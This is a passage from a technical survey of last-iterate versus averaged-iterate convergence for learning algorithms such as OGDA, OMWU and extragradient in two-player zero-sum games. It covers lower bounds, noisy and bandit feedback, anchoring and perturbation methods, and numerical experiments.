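Longer steps would help if the players knew that every singular value was small. But a game may also have a singular value of L, and OGDA then diverges unless η < 1/(√3·L). With that limit on η, the gap in the worst game is at least about 1.05·L/√T for large T.

With η = 0.5, T = 10,000 and the worst value of σ, 0.02, the last iterate has a gap of about 0.012, while the average of all 10,000 iterates has a gap of about 0.0001. The players' distance to the solution shrinks by only 39 percent, but they circle it about 16 times, so errors on opposite sides cancel in the average.

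### Which methods the barrier covers

Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, prove a bound of this kind for extragradient and many related methods. Write the gradient of a bilinear problem as Jz + b, where J contains A and −A', and b moves the solution away from the origin. The theorem covers methods of the form

zₜ₊₁ = C(J)zₜ + N(J)b,

with the same C and N at every step. The method must converge to the solution for every invertible J of this type, and N must be a polynomial in J of degree at most k − 1, which corresponds to k gradient evaluations per step. Some such restriction is necessary, because a method with C = 0 and N = −J⁻¹ would solve the problem in one step.

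For any such method and any T, there is a bilinear problem with gradients that change at rate at most L, and with its solution at distance D from the start, such that the gap at step T is at least

LD² / (k√(20T)).

Extragradient has k = 2, so its lower bound is about 0.11·LD²/√T. The bound applies to step T itself, so it rules out a method that does well at T and badly soon afterwards.

The proof uses games in which all singular values equal a single number ν. Convergence to the solution requires C(J) = I + N(J)J, so C is a polynomial that equals 1 at zero. Each step multiplies the distance to the solution by |C(iν)|, and the real part of C(iν) is a polynomial in ν² of degree at most k/2. A low-degree polynomial that is bounded on an interval has a bounded slope there, so if this polynomial stays bounded for all ν up to L, it cannot drop quickly from 1 near ν = 0. So at ν of order L/(k√T),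 the distance after T steps is still a fixed fraction of the initial distance, and the gap is that fraction times νD².

Bounding the payoff error, |f(x, y) − f(x*, y*)|, takes more care. As the players circle the solution of f = νxy, the payoff equals its equilibrium value whenever x or y passes through zero, so the error at T could be zero by chance. Golowich and colleagues therefore consider the worst-case errors at both T and 2T, and show that the larger is at least LD²/(36k√T).

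The theorem doesn't apply to averaging, because the newest iterate gets weight 1/t in the average, and no fixed C and N can reproduce a weight that changes with t. Changing the update over time isn't enough by itself to get a faster rate, though. Golowich and colleagues show that extragradient with decaying step sizes still converges no faster than 1/√T.

Using many gradients per step helps. With k gradient evaluations per step and N_g in total, there are T = N_g/k steps, and the lower bound becomes LD²/√(20·k·N_g). When k is close to N_g, the bound is only of order LD²/N_g.

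OGDA falls outside this class because each iterate depends on the previous two. Golowich and colleagues' paper on OGDA covers rules in which the next iterate is a fixed linear combination of the last p iterates and their gradients. For every such rule, there are constants c and T₀ such that, for each T ≥ T₀, some bilinear game and starting point have a gap of at least cLD²/√T at one of the steps T to T + p − 1.

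Here c and T₀ may depend on the rule, so if the coefficients are chosen to suit a T known in advance, c might shrink as T grows. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a two-step rule for minimisation, shows that the constant in the central lemma depends on the coefficients. Golowich and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, of order LD²/T, with a constant common to all rules, and they leave open whether 1/√T holds with such a constant.

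### A game on which OMWU returns to a large gap

For OGDA the worst gap at least shrinks as T grows. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove that OMWU with a constant step size has no uniform last-iterate rate at all. Their game is

A = [ 1/2 + δ, 1/2 ; 0, 1 ],

where δ is small and, as before, the first player pays the second. Let p and q be the probabilities of the first row and the first column. The only equilibrium is

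p* = 1/(1 + δ), q* = 1/(2(1 + δ)),

so the first player almost always chooses the first row, and the second mixes nearly equally.

The second player's payoff from the first column exceeds that from the second by (1 + δ)p − 1. This difference ranges from −1 to δ, so q can fall quickly but rise only slowly.

Suppose that δ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and both players start at 1/2. The path then has three stages.

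1. For about 130 steps the second column is better, and q falls to about 0.07. With q that low, the first row is better for the first player, and p rises past p*.
2. The first column is now slightly better, by at most 0.01 per round. OMWU adds at most 0.001 to the second player's log-odds at each step, so q takes about 2,500 steps to climb back to q*. During all this time the first row keeps winning, and the probability of the second row falls to around 10⁻³⁰.
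3. Once q passes q*, the second row becomes better for the first player. But its probability is so small that it needs another 2,500 steps to recover. Meanwhile p stays above p*, so the second player keeps raising q, which reaches about 0.92.

The duality gap is 0.25 at the start and 0.43 after about 5,100 steps. During the second stage, however, it never exceeds 0.01, because the second player can gain at most δ and the first player is already using the better row. Judged by the gap alone, the method would appear to converge for 2,500 steps before the gap rose again.

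The second and third stages together last about 5/(ηδ) steps, so we can make the large gap occur as late as we like by choosing a small enough δ. With η = 0.1, for example, δ = 0.00005 puts the gap at about step one million.

If some function of T and the numbers of actions bounded the gap in every game and went to zero as T grew, then after some time T₀ it would be below the constant gap that the theorem guarantees. But for small enough δ, the game has that gap at some time after T₀, which contradicts the bound. The constant is tiny, about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for OMWU, because the proof uses crude estimates at each stage, but the argument works with any positive constant that does not depend on δ.

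OMWU does eventually converge to the equilibrium of this game through smaller and smaller cycles, but it is slow near the equilibrium too. The variance of the first player's equilibrium strategy is about δ and the second player's is about 1/4, so the frequency formula gives ω² ≈ δ/4. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, reducing the distance to the equilibrium tenfold in this final phase takes about 184,000 steps.

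### Why memory causes the problem

OMWU chooses each strategy from the total of all past payoffs, with the latest counted twice. By the end of the second stage, the first player's log-odds in favour of the first row have risen to nearly 70, compared with 4.6 at equilibrium. Later losses must cancel all of that excess before the second row gets a noticeable probability.

OGDA goes through similar first and second stages. But when p reaches 1, the projection stops it there, and no excess builds up. As soon as the second row becomes better, p starts to fall, and play spirals in towards the equilibrium. Cai and colleagues describe this difference as forgetfulness.

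The same lower bound holds for a family of methods that minimise the total past loss plus a penalty on the strategy. The family includes OMWU and the versions with log-barrier, Tsallis and squared Euclidean penalties. The Euclidean version is the most informative because OGDA uses the same penalty. The two methods agree as long as play stays in the interior. At the boundary, OGDA takes its next step from the projected strategy, while the other method keeps adding to an unprojected total that can move far past the boundary. So the steepness of the entropy near the boundary cannot fully explain OMWU's failure.

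Poker programs offer some practical support. Classical regret matching lets its running totals of regret go negative, while its successor, regret matching plus, resets negative totals to zero. The two have similar regret guarantees, but regret matching plus does much better on large games. Earlier researchers had suspected that large negative totals made classical regret matching slow to adapt.

Replacing each action with n identical copies extends the result to games with 2n actions per player. OMWU gives the copies together exactly the probability it would have given the original, so the constant gap persists. For the other penalties, one must also rescale the payoffs by a power of n. Cai and colleagues expect decreasing step sizes to have the same problem, since smaller steps also slow the recovery, but do not prove it.

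### How slowly KL can fall

In the game above, one player's equilibrium strategy is close to pure and the other's is balanced. Lazarsfeld and colleagues find that KL falls most slowly when both strategies are close to pure. Both players may then almost stop playing one of their actions, and the payoff variance, which controls how fast KL falls, can be exponentially small.

Their lower bound holds for any T ≥ 3 and their usual small step sizes. Some two-action game with payoffs between −1 and 1, whose smallest equilibrium probability for each player is δ, satisfies

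KLₜ ≥ KL₀ · exp(−40η² exp(−1/δ) · t) for every t up to T.

The bound holds for a set of starting points with positive area, and KL₀ is at most 6 at each of them. With δ = 0.1, the factor exp(−1/δ) is about 0.00005.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues call their upper bound tight because of this theorem, but the two bounds match only in form. For a uniform start and δ = 0.1, the corresponding factor in the upper bound is about 10⁻¹², roughly 50 million times smaller than the theorem's. A total running time polynomial in 1/δ also remains possible, since the theorem doesn't show that play stays near the boundary for exponentially many steps.

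### When the best iterate is good and the last is not

Since the gap in the game of Cai and colleagues stays small throughout the second stage, the last iterate alone gives a poor picture of the run. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the small-step calculation gives these gaps after about 5,100 steps of OMWU:

| Strategies evaluated | Duality gap |
|---|---|
| Last pair | 0.43 |
| All pairs played, mean of their gaps | 0.13 |
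| Best single pair | 0.004 |
| Average strategies | 0.0025 |

The second row also gives the expected gap of a pair chosen at random from the run. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025) proves that for OMWU this expected gap has no uniform bound that falls like a power of T. OGDA has such a bound, of order 1/√T.

Bounds for the best iterate have improved quickly. In 2024 Cai and colleagues could show only that the best iterate's gap falls like 1/log T in their family of games. The paper on separation proved a rate of T^(−1/6) for all two-action games with an interior equilibrium, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved this to √(log T)/√T for the same games. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10¹² steps under the T^(−1/6) bound and 10,000 under the new one.

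The square root comes roughly from the following argument. With uniform starts, KL is at most 2 log 2, about 1.39, and each step lowers it by at least η²/20 times the payoff variance. So at one of the first T steps, the payoff variance must be at most 28/(η²T). In the interior, this implies a gap of order 1/(η√T). This implication fails near the boundary, because a player who almost never uses the better action has a small payoff variance but could gain a lot by switching to it. Lazarsfeld and colleagues handle that case by following the path of a two-action game exactly. They conjecture the same rate for larger games, where even a polynomial rate is unproved.

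The exponent 1/2 is the best possible for a fixed step size. If a game has an interior equilibrium away from (1/2, 1/2) and its payoffs are scaled down to order 1/(η√T), the KL divergence can fall by only a small constant in T steps. Play therefore stays away from the equilibrium, and the gap stays of order 1/(η√T).

The uniform start also matters. If both players start close enough to the wrong pure strategies, OMWU keeps them there for T steps, and none of those iterates has a small duality gap. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove a best-iterate lower bound on the duality gap for non-uniform starts.

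No such rate exists in the other two measures. For every T ≥ 2, Lazarsfeld and colleagues find a two-action game with payoffs between −1 and 1 in which, from uniform starts,

TV ≥ 1/3 and KL ≥ 1/9 at every step up to T.

This negative result is not specific to OMWU, since it also holds for OGDA. If both players use one action 90 percent of the time at equilibrium, multiplying all the payoffs by a tiny positive number leaves the equilibrium unchanged. But players who start at 1/2 with a fixed step size then hardly move in T rounds, so TV stays near 0.8. Requiring the largest payoff to be 1 would not help, because adding a constant to every payoff affects neither method. The duality gap in such a game is tiny from the start, which is why uniform rates are possible only in that measure.

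### The general limit of 1/T

None of these lower bounds covers every way of learning a game. Tsuchiya credits a 2011 paper by Daskalakis and colleagues with the broader lower bound, of order 1/T, for strongly uncoupled learning. In this setting, each player sees only the payoffs that their own actions would have earned in past rounds, and not the opponent's strategies or number of actions. The older condition of uncoupled learning, under which a player may not use the other's payoffs, doesn't restrict the players in a two-player zero-sum game, because those payoffs are the player's own with the sign reversed.

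Optimization theory has a similar 1/T limit for methods that use only gradients. The classical proofs need at least as many dimensions as steps, because with fewer, a method might recover the whole matrix from its gradients and then solve the problem exactly.

The average of OMWU already reaches the limit in T, with an additional factor that is logarithmic in the numbers of actions. Tsuchiya shows that OMWU cannot avoid this factor. In the hard game, a player who uses action 1 gains Δ from an opponent who does not, and nobody pays in any other case. Action 1 is then better by exactly Δ whatever the opponent does. Starting from m equally likely actions, OMWU plays it at round t with probability

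1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−ηΔt)).

A smaller Δ reduces the regret from each mistake but lengthens the learning proportionally, so the total regret stays close to (log m)/η. Tsuchiya chooses Δ of order log(mT)/(ηT), which makes the remaining error vanish as T grows. With ten actions per player and η = 1/2, the players' regrets add up to about 9.2, compared with the upper bound of 10.2 for any game. This result is specific to OMWU. A player who always chose the action with the best record would have bounded regret in this game, but much more regret in other games.

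### Anchoring

Can a last iterate also reach 1/T? Anchored methods do, by pulling each new iterate back towards the starting point with a force that weakens over time. Their common ancestor is a 1967 scheme by Halpern. Let M(z) be the result of one step of an ordinary method, such as extragradient, from the point z. The anchored version is

zₜ₊₁ = z₀/(t + 2) + ((t + 1)/(t + 2)) · M(zₜ).

Pulling the players back to where they began seems a strange way to speed them up. On an unconstrained bilinear problem with its solution at zero, M is multiplication by a fixed matrix, and multiplying the equation by t + 2 gives

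(t + 2)zₜ₊₁ = z₀ + M(t + 1)zₜ.

It follows that the last iterate zₜ of the anchored method is the average of the ordinary method's iterates z₀, Mz₀, M²z₀, …, Mᵗz₀. The anchoring weights change with t, so the lower bound for stationary methods does not apply.

The equivalence fails when the problem is not linear, since averaging then has no simple relation to the steps, but a rate of 1/T is still possible. Cai and colleagues' 2025 paper on averages and last iterates cites anchored versions of both extragradient and OGDA that converge at this rate in convex–concave problems. The constants in these bounds grow polynomially with the number of actions.

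A different approach adds a penalty to the payoffs that makes the equilibrium unique and play converge linearly to it. This equilibrium differs slightly from the original game's, so the penalty must be small. Tuning the penalty for a chosen step T gives a gap of order (log T)/T, but only at that step. Shrinking the penalty during the run gives a guarantee at every step, but at a slower rate of about T^(−1/4).

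### Turning any average into a last iterate

The reduction of Cai and colleagues makes the link between averages and last iterates explicit. Each player runs a learning method such as OMWU privately. Call its strategies p₁, p₂, … for the first player and q₁, q₂, … for the second. Instead of playing pₜ and qₜ, the players play the running averages

p̄ₜ = (p₁ + … + pₜ)/t and q̄ₜ = (q₁ + … + qₜ)/t.

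The private method needs to know how each action would have done against qₜ, which the opponent never played. But the first player observes Aq̄ₜ, and payoffs are linear, so

Aqₜ = t·Aq̄ₜ − (t − 1)·Aq̄ₜ₋₁.

The player can compute the right side from two observations and pass the result to the private method. By induction, both private methods receive exactly the payoffs they would have received by playing each other directly. The private methods' iterates may cycle forever, but the players play only the averages of those iterates.

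Suppose that in matching pennies the second player's private strategies are to play heads with probability 0.5 and then 0.7, but the second player actually plays heads with probability 0.5 and then 0.6. If q is the probability actually played, the first player's expected loss from heads is 2q − 1. The first player therefore sees losses of 0 and 0.2, and recovers 2 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.4, which is the expected loss from heads against the private strategy 0.7.

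With OMWU as the private method and a step size of 1/2, the strategies played at every round t satisfy the earlier bound on the gap of OMWU's average, (2(log m + log n) + 1)/t. This bound grows only logarithmically with the numbers of actions, a large improvement on the anchored methods. Tsuchiya proves a lower bound showing that, up to constant factors, no analysis of this scheme can give a bound on the players' total loss relative to best responses with better dependence on T or the numbers of actions.

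### Does this last iterate serve its purpose?

One reason for wanting last-iterate convergence was that players bear the losses from the strategies they actually play, and the reduction keeps these losses low. In the game with δ = 0.01, the gaps of OMWU's own strategies with η = 0.1 add up to about 670 over the first 5,100 rounds. Under the reduction, with a step size of 1/2, the total is at most 36. The strategies played also become steadier over time, because an average over t rounds changes by at most order 1/t in the next round.

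It is less convincing as an account of how firms or bidding programs learn. It shows that players could reach equilibrium day by day if they all adopted this rule. If they use plain OMWU, their play still cycles.

The rule also depends on the opponent cooperating. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies plays heads for 99 rounds and then switches to tails. The loss from heads drops from 1 to −1, and the formula gives a loss of 100 × (−1) − 99 × 1 = −199, far outside the game's range of −1 to 1. Cai and colleagues suggest that players track their own regret and switch to a standard method if that regret exceeds what the reduction could produce. This restores the usual √T guarantee against an adversary.

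The reduction also loses the last iterate's exponential convergence in easy games. In ordinary matching pennies with η = 0.1 and a start at p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, OGDA's gap after 1,000 steps is below 10⁻⁹. If the players ran OGDA privately and played the averages, the gap would be about 0.003, because the averages would still include the early rounds.

With neural networks, the reduction still faces the original obstacle to averaging. Cai and colleagues state that the reduction requires linear payoffs and running averages. In a small matrix game, the average is one more vector to store, but for a language model one would have to keep the old models or train a new one to imitate their mixture. OGDA, OMWU and the anchored methods need no such mixture, but their guarantees for convex–concave problems do not cover the weights of a network either.

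## Noisy payoffs and the variance that remains at equilibrium

So far both players have received exact payoff vectors, such as Aq for the first player. In actual play they usually see less, because the opponent plays one action drawn from q. At best, the first player observes how each of their own actions would have done against that action. These observations equal Aq on average, but each contains an error, and the errors persist when both players reach equilibrium.

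### Mixed strategies make their own noise

In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, the players are at equilibrium when both show heads half the time. The first player's exact payoff vector Aq* is then (0, 0), so the player has no reason to change strategy. But the second player shows either heads or tails in each round, so the first player observes (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A gradient step based on either observation moves the first player away from the equilibrium.

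The noise variance at equilibrium, V, is the expected squared length of these errors, added over the two players, when both play the equilibrium. In matching pennies each player contributes 2, so V = 4. With sampled actions and otherwise fixed payoffs, the general formula is

V = trace(AΣ_qA') + trace(A'Σ_pA),

where Σ_p and Σ_q are the equilibrium variances. A pure equilibrium has V = 0, since the players then always draw the same actions.

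Payoff variance, by contrast, is zero at every equilibrium. As the players approach a mixed equilibrium, the payoff differences that could guide them therefore shrink towards zero, while the noise stays the same size.

### Why smaller steps do not help

Take f(x, y) = xy and suppose the players observe y + a and x + b instead of y and x. The errors a and b have mean zero and are independent from step to step, and V is the expected value of a² + b². Stochastic extragradient uses such noisy gradients for both its trial step and its actual step. If both steps contain the same errors, the result is

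xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)xₜ − ηyₜ − ηa − η²b,

yₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)yₜ + ηxₜ + ηb − η²a.

Square both, add them and take expectations. With Rₜ for the expected squared distance from the solution,

Rₜ₊₁ = (1 − η² + η⁴)Rₜ + (η² + η⁴)V.

R therefore settles at V(1 + η²)/(1 − η²). Reducing η brings this down towards V but never below it.

In minimisation, by contrast, small steps can make the squared distance as small as one likes. Noisy gradient descent on x²/2 shrinks the squared distance by a fraction of about 2η per step, while the noise adds only η²V, so it settles near ηV/2. In the game, the contraction is only of order η², the same order as the noise, so smaller steps don't lower the limit. Decreasing the step size over time doesn't help either, because if R starts at V or above, the recursion keeps it there for any sequence of step sizes up to 1. For small steps, OGDA has the same limit of V because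 its contraction is the same.

If the payoff is σxy, the limit becomes V/σ². In matching pennies σ = 2 and V = 4, so the squared distance would settle at 1, the same as the squared distance from the equilibrium to a corner of the simplex. The actual value is smaller because the noise weakens towards the corners and the projection keeps the strategies inside the simplex. But the strategies still move around a large part of the simplex without converging.

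For any game with a unique interior equilibrium and sampled actions, the same calculation gives a limit of trace(Σ_p) + trace(Σ_q), again ignoring the boundary and changes in the noise. This is the expected squared distance between the equilibrium and a pair of pure actions drawn from it. The size of the payoffs doesn't affect this limit, because larger payoffs strengthen the pull and the noise equally. The players can reduce V a hundredfold by holding their strategies fixed for 100 rounds and averaging what they observe, but then each step takes 100 rounds.

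In *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove a general bound for unconstrained problems in which the payoff matrix may be random. They use a fixed step size and the same random sample in the trial and actual steps. The effect of the starting distance then decays exponentially, and the expected squared distance that remains is at most 3V/λ. For a fixed payoff matrix, λ is the square of its smallest singular value, so the neighbourhood is largest in the weakest direction. On f(x, y) = xy their step size is 1/√2, and the formula above gives exactly 3V, so the bound is tight there. They also state a lower bound that extends earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues. On some problems, no sequence of permitted step sizes can bring the last iterate closer than a constant times V.

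### Averaging and restarts

The average of the iterates does converge. Summing the update for xy over K steps shows that the squared error of the average is about V/K for large K, as expected from averaging K noisy measurements. With V = 0.01, a starting distance of 1 and 10,000 steps, the average is typically about 0.001 from the solution, while the last iterate is about 0.1 away even with a small step size.

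Li and colleagues prove a bound of this order for all the problems in their setting. The starting point's contribution to the squared error falls only as 1/K², so they add restarts. Each time the expected squared distance has dropped by a factor of e², about 7.4, the method restarts from its current average. Restarting stops when the remaining distance is about the size of the noise neighbourhood, after which the method only averages. With this schedule the starting point's contribution decays exponentially, but the schedule requires knowing the smallest singular value.

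V can be zero even when the gradients are noisy elsewhere. For example, suppose a random factor multiplies the payoff f(x, y) = xy on each round. The gradients are noisy away from the solution but exact at it, because there the factor multiplies zero. The last iterate of stochastic extragradient then converges exponentially without averaging. Restarted averaging is faster, taking a number of steps proportional to the condition number κ instead of κ². If κ = 10 and the randomness in the matrix is very small, the bounds imply about 125 steps per tenfold reduction in distance with restarts and about 1,840 without. The method restarts roughly once per turn around the solution, which gives errors on opposite sides time to cancel.

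### A larger trial step than actual step

*Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) keeps the last iterate but uses a larger step size, γ̂, for the trial step than the step size γ for the actual one. On f(x, y) = xy, each step shrinks the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of about 2γγ̂ − γ², while the noise adds about γ²V. Making γ much smaller than γ̂ therefore reduces the noise more than it reduces the shrinkage.

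| Trial step γ̂ | Actual step γ | Squared distance settles at | Steps per tenfold reduction in distance, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 V | 463 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 V | 46,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.053 V | 2,420 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0051 V | 23,100 |

Shrinking only the actual step over time makes the last iterate converge to the solution. For bilinear problems with a fixed matrix, Li and colleagues quote the resulting rate: the squared distance to the solution falls like V/K. The constant contains 1/σ_min⁴, so the rate depends on the instance.

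The remedy turns out to depend on a detail of the sampling. Yoon and Loizou (2026), in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove that unequal step sizes can fail if the trial and actual steps share one random sample, even though they work with two independent samples. A family of examples from their paper makes the reason visible. Let J turn the pair z = (x, y) by 90 degrees, and suppose that the observed gradient is, with equal probability,

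ρz + (1 + ν)Jz or −ρz + (1 − ν)Jz.

The average gradient is Jz, the gradient of a plain bilinear game. The trial step adds a correction of γγ̂ times one sampled gradient map applied to another. With independent samples, the correction averages to −γγ̂z, which points inwards. With a shared sample, its radial part is −γγ̂(1 + ν² − ρ²)z. If ρ² > 1 + ν², the radial part points outwards whatever the ratio of step sizes.

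Neither shared nor independent sampling is always safer. When every sample is itself a bilinear game, as in Li and colleagues' setting, ρ is zero. A shared sample then strengthens the pull towards equilibrium, whereas independent samples with equal step sizes drive the iterates away from it if ν > 1.

### Pulling play towards a reference point

The penalties mentioned earlier, which make play converge to a slightly shifted equilibrium, also help against noise. This approach is called payoff perturbation. On f(x, y) = xy, a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference point (r₁, r₂) changes the first player's gradient to y + τ(x − r₁), and the second player's in the same way. The inward pull is now of order ητ, so even plain gradient play converges towards the perturbed equilibrium if η is small enough. Its squared distance from that equilibrium settles near

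ηV/(2τ − η),

which does go to zero as η shrinks. For τ = 0.1 and η = 0.01 it is about 0.053V.

The perturbed equilibrium here lies τ/√(1 + τ²) times as far from the true solution as the reference point does, or about a tenth as far when τ = 0.1. If the players choose τ and η for a run of T steps, ητT must be large enough for the effect of the starting point to fade, so η must be at least of order 1/(τT). With η of that order, the noise keeps the players at a distance of order 1/(τ√T) from the perturbed equilibrium, which is itself shifted from the true solution by order τ. These two errors are equal when τ is of order T^(−1/4), and the total error then has the same order.

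*Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) removes the shift without making τ small. It resets the reference point, called a slingshot strategy, to the current strategy at intervals. Without noise, each reset multiplies the distance by τ/√(1 + τ²), exactly as a proximal point step with s = 1/τ does. With noise, the resets must be far enough apart for the players to get close to each perturbed equilibrium. The method in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) guarantees a gap of order T^(−1/7) under noisy feedback, up to logarithms.

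Later work has improved on this exponent. According to Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, two other 2026 papers reach T^(−1/4) when the players know T in advance but only t^(−1/5) when the bound must hold at every step. Kim and Alacaoglu close this difference with an anchored version of plain gradient play:

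zₜ₊₁ = Π((1 − βₜ)zₜ + βₜz₀ − ηₜgₜ),

where gₜ is one noisy gradient, βₜ = 2/(t + 2), and ηₜ is proportional to (t + 2)^(−3/4). The ratio βₜ/ηₜ plays the part of τ and shrinks like t^(−1/4). The noise leaves a squared distance of order ηₜ²/βₜ, which is t^(−1/2), so the error from noise and the error from the anchor both fall like t^(−1/4).

Their second method converges at a rate of t^(−1/2), but it requires evaluating the same random sample at two different strategy pairs. It keeps a running gradient estimate and corrects it by the change between the two evaluations, so the noise largely cancels. A computer sampling rows and columns of a known matrix can evaluate a sample twice, but two players in a game can't, because they would have to replay a past random event with different strategies.

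### Seeing only one's own payoff

Under bandit feedback, a player sees the payoff of the action they played and nothing about their other actions. The standard estimate of the whole payoff vector divides the observed loss by the probability of the action played and puts zero everywhere else. It is correct on average but can be very noisy. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, give the expected squared length of one player's estimate, for losses between 0 and 1, as

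Σₐ E[loss² | a] / p(a).

An action with equilibrium probability 0.01 whose loss is always 1/2 contributes 25 to this sum. Rare actions therefore increase the noise in a player's own estimates. With full vectors of sampled payoffs, rare actions reduce the noise instead. In the two games with D = 2 compared earlier, the observed difference between a player's two actions has variance D²q*(1 − q*), which is 1 at the balanced equilibrium and 0.36 at the lopsided one.

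The average strategies can still reach a gap of order T^(−1/2) under bandit feedback. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that the last iterate can't if the first player never sees the second player's actions. Their hard games have random losses of 0 or 1, with means

[ 2/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε ; 1/3, 2/3 ].

The second player should mix equally whatever ε is, but the first player's equilibrium probability of the first row is 1/(2 − 6ε). This is about 0.515 for ε = 0.01 and about 0.485 for ε = −0.01. To reach a gap much smaller than |ε|, the first player must learn the sign of ε.

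Suppose the second player chooses the first column with probability 1/2 + δ. The first row then has a mean loss of 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε, and the second row's mean loss doesn't depend on ε. If δ = 0, the first player loses half the time with either row, whatever the value of ε, and so learns nothing about ε. Otherwise, each round provides information of order (δε)², and the sum of (δε)² over the run must reach a positive constant before the first player can reliably identify the sign of ε.

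But a small gap forces δ to be small. If the gap falls like t^(−r), δ at round t is at most of that order, and the total information is of order ε²T^(1−2r). For ε of order T^(−r), this is T^(1−4r), which stays bounded away from zero only if r ≤ 1/4. This problem does not arise for average strategies because the second player can switch between δ = 1/2 and δ = −1/2, which gives the first player strong signals while the average stays at 1/2.

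The exponent depends on how we measure the random gap. The bound is T^(−1/4) for the root mean square gap. It is T^(−1/3) for the expected gap, because the players can then explore aggressively in a small fraction π of rounds. This exploration adds about π to the expected gap and leaves an estimation error of about 1/√(πT). Both terms are about T^(−1/3) when π = T^(−1/3).

### Methods that reach the limit

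*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gave an early bound of order t^(−1/8) on the gap in this setting, which holds with high probability. The later reduction from averages to last iterates improved the rate to t^(−1/5).

Fiegel and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a method in which the players explore in some rounds and play their best current estimates in the others. It reaches both limits up to logarithmic factors, but both players must explore in the same rounds, so they need a shared random number at the start. A second method uses an entropy perturbation instead of a shared random number, but the players must know the number of rounds, T. With ten actions per player, its bound on the root mean square gap is 9.1·(20/T)^(1/4), which falls to 0.1 only after about 1.4 billion rounds.

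Their 2026 paper removes both requirements. Each player runs a perturbed method with a log-barrier penalty, and with high probability the gap falls like t^(−1/4) at every round, up to logarithms. With exact payoffs, the log-barrier was slow near lopsided equilibria because it moves a probability p by an amount proportional to p². Under bandit feedback, these small steps help. A payoff estimate can be as large as 1/p, so the resulting change is at most of order p, and a single unlucky draw can't change a rare action's probability disproportionately. Fiegel and colleagues don't compute the constants, which they expect to be large in theory.

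Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, reach the same order with high probability when the players choose points from general convex sets. In each round, a player observes one number, the payoff x'Ay of the chosen points. This payoff is exact because no actions are sampled, so the noise comes only from the opponent's experiments.

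The method builds on the reduction in which players play running averages. To recover the opponent's private strategy, a player multiplies observations by t, which also multiplies their errors by t. Maiti and colleagues therefore keep the average fixed for a whole phase, and phase t lasts about t³ rounds. In half of these rounds, on average, the player mixes in a small amount of a random test point, then estimates the gradient by comparing payoffs with and without it. The estimate's error is of order t^(−3/2), so it stays small after multiplication by t. After t phases, the players have used about t⁴ rounds and have a gap of order 1/t, which gives the exponent 1/4. The lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues concerns sampled actions, so it doesn't show that this rate is the best possible here.

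### Seeing the opponent's actions as well

The hard games become much easier if the first player can see which column the opponent chose. The mean loss is 2/3 − ε when the players choose the first row and first column, so the first player learns about ε at a steady rate even at δ = 0. Fiegel and colleagues note that players who see each other's actions could estimate the entire matrix to within order t^(−1/2), provided they keep playing every action often enough.

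*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to prove a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2) with this information. Its method estimates the payoff matrix and periodically solves a perturbed version of the game. With d actions per player, the bound is of order d²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, September 2026) improved the bound to √(d/t) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound for a single player choosing among d actions with unknown payoffs.

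Zhang's method also plays averages, but in phases. At the start of a phase, the players have a baseline pair with a gap of at most e. Two private learners search for a better pair, and the players gradually mix the learners' average into the baseline. With high probability, the gap stays below 1.25e throughout the phase and ends below e/2. A phase takes about d/e² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so the last phase accounts for most of the rounds and the gap after t rounds is of order √(d/t).

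A private learner may favour an action that the players rarely play, which makes its payoff estimate very noisy. The method therefore gives such rounds less weight in the average and lowers the learner's probability of that action.

The constants in the proof are large. For a game with two actions per player and 90 percent confidence, the prescribed first phase lasts at least 3.9 million rounds and only lowers the guaranteed gap from 2 to 1. The players must also coordinate through a shared record of actions and payoffs, because each needs both players' current strategies to compute the next update. This is easy in self-play or when training a language model on pairs of answers, where one program records everything, but two independent firms would have to agree on the method beforehand.

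## What numerical experiments add

The proven bounds often overestimate the number of steps a method needs by many orders of magnitude, so simulations give a better idea of how fast it usually is. Simulations can also reveal cycles and the step size at which a method stops converging. But each run covers one game, one starting point and a finite number of steps, and all three choices can change the apparent result.

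### A random game with 32 actions per player

Wei and colleagues drew a 32 × 32 payoff matrix with entries uniform between −1 and 1, and rescaled it so that its largest singular value was 1. Such a game has a unique equilibrium with probability one. They ran OGDA and OMWU at a series of step sizes and plotted the logarithm of the KL divergence at each iteration. They used the endpoint of a much longer OGDA run in place of the unknown equilibrium, after checking that OMWU approached the same point.

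On such a plot, a straight line means exponential convergence. Every curve eventually became straight, and larger steps generally made it steeper. OGDA was usually faster than OMWU, which diverged at step sizes of 11 and above.

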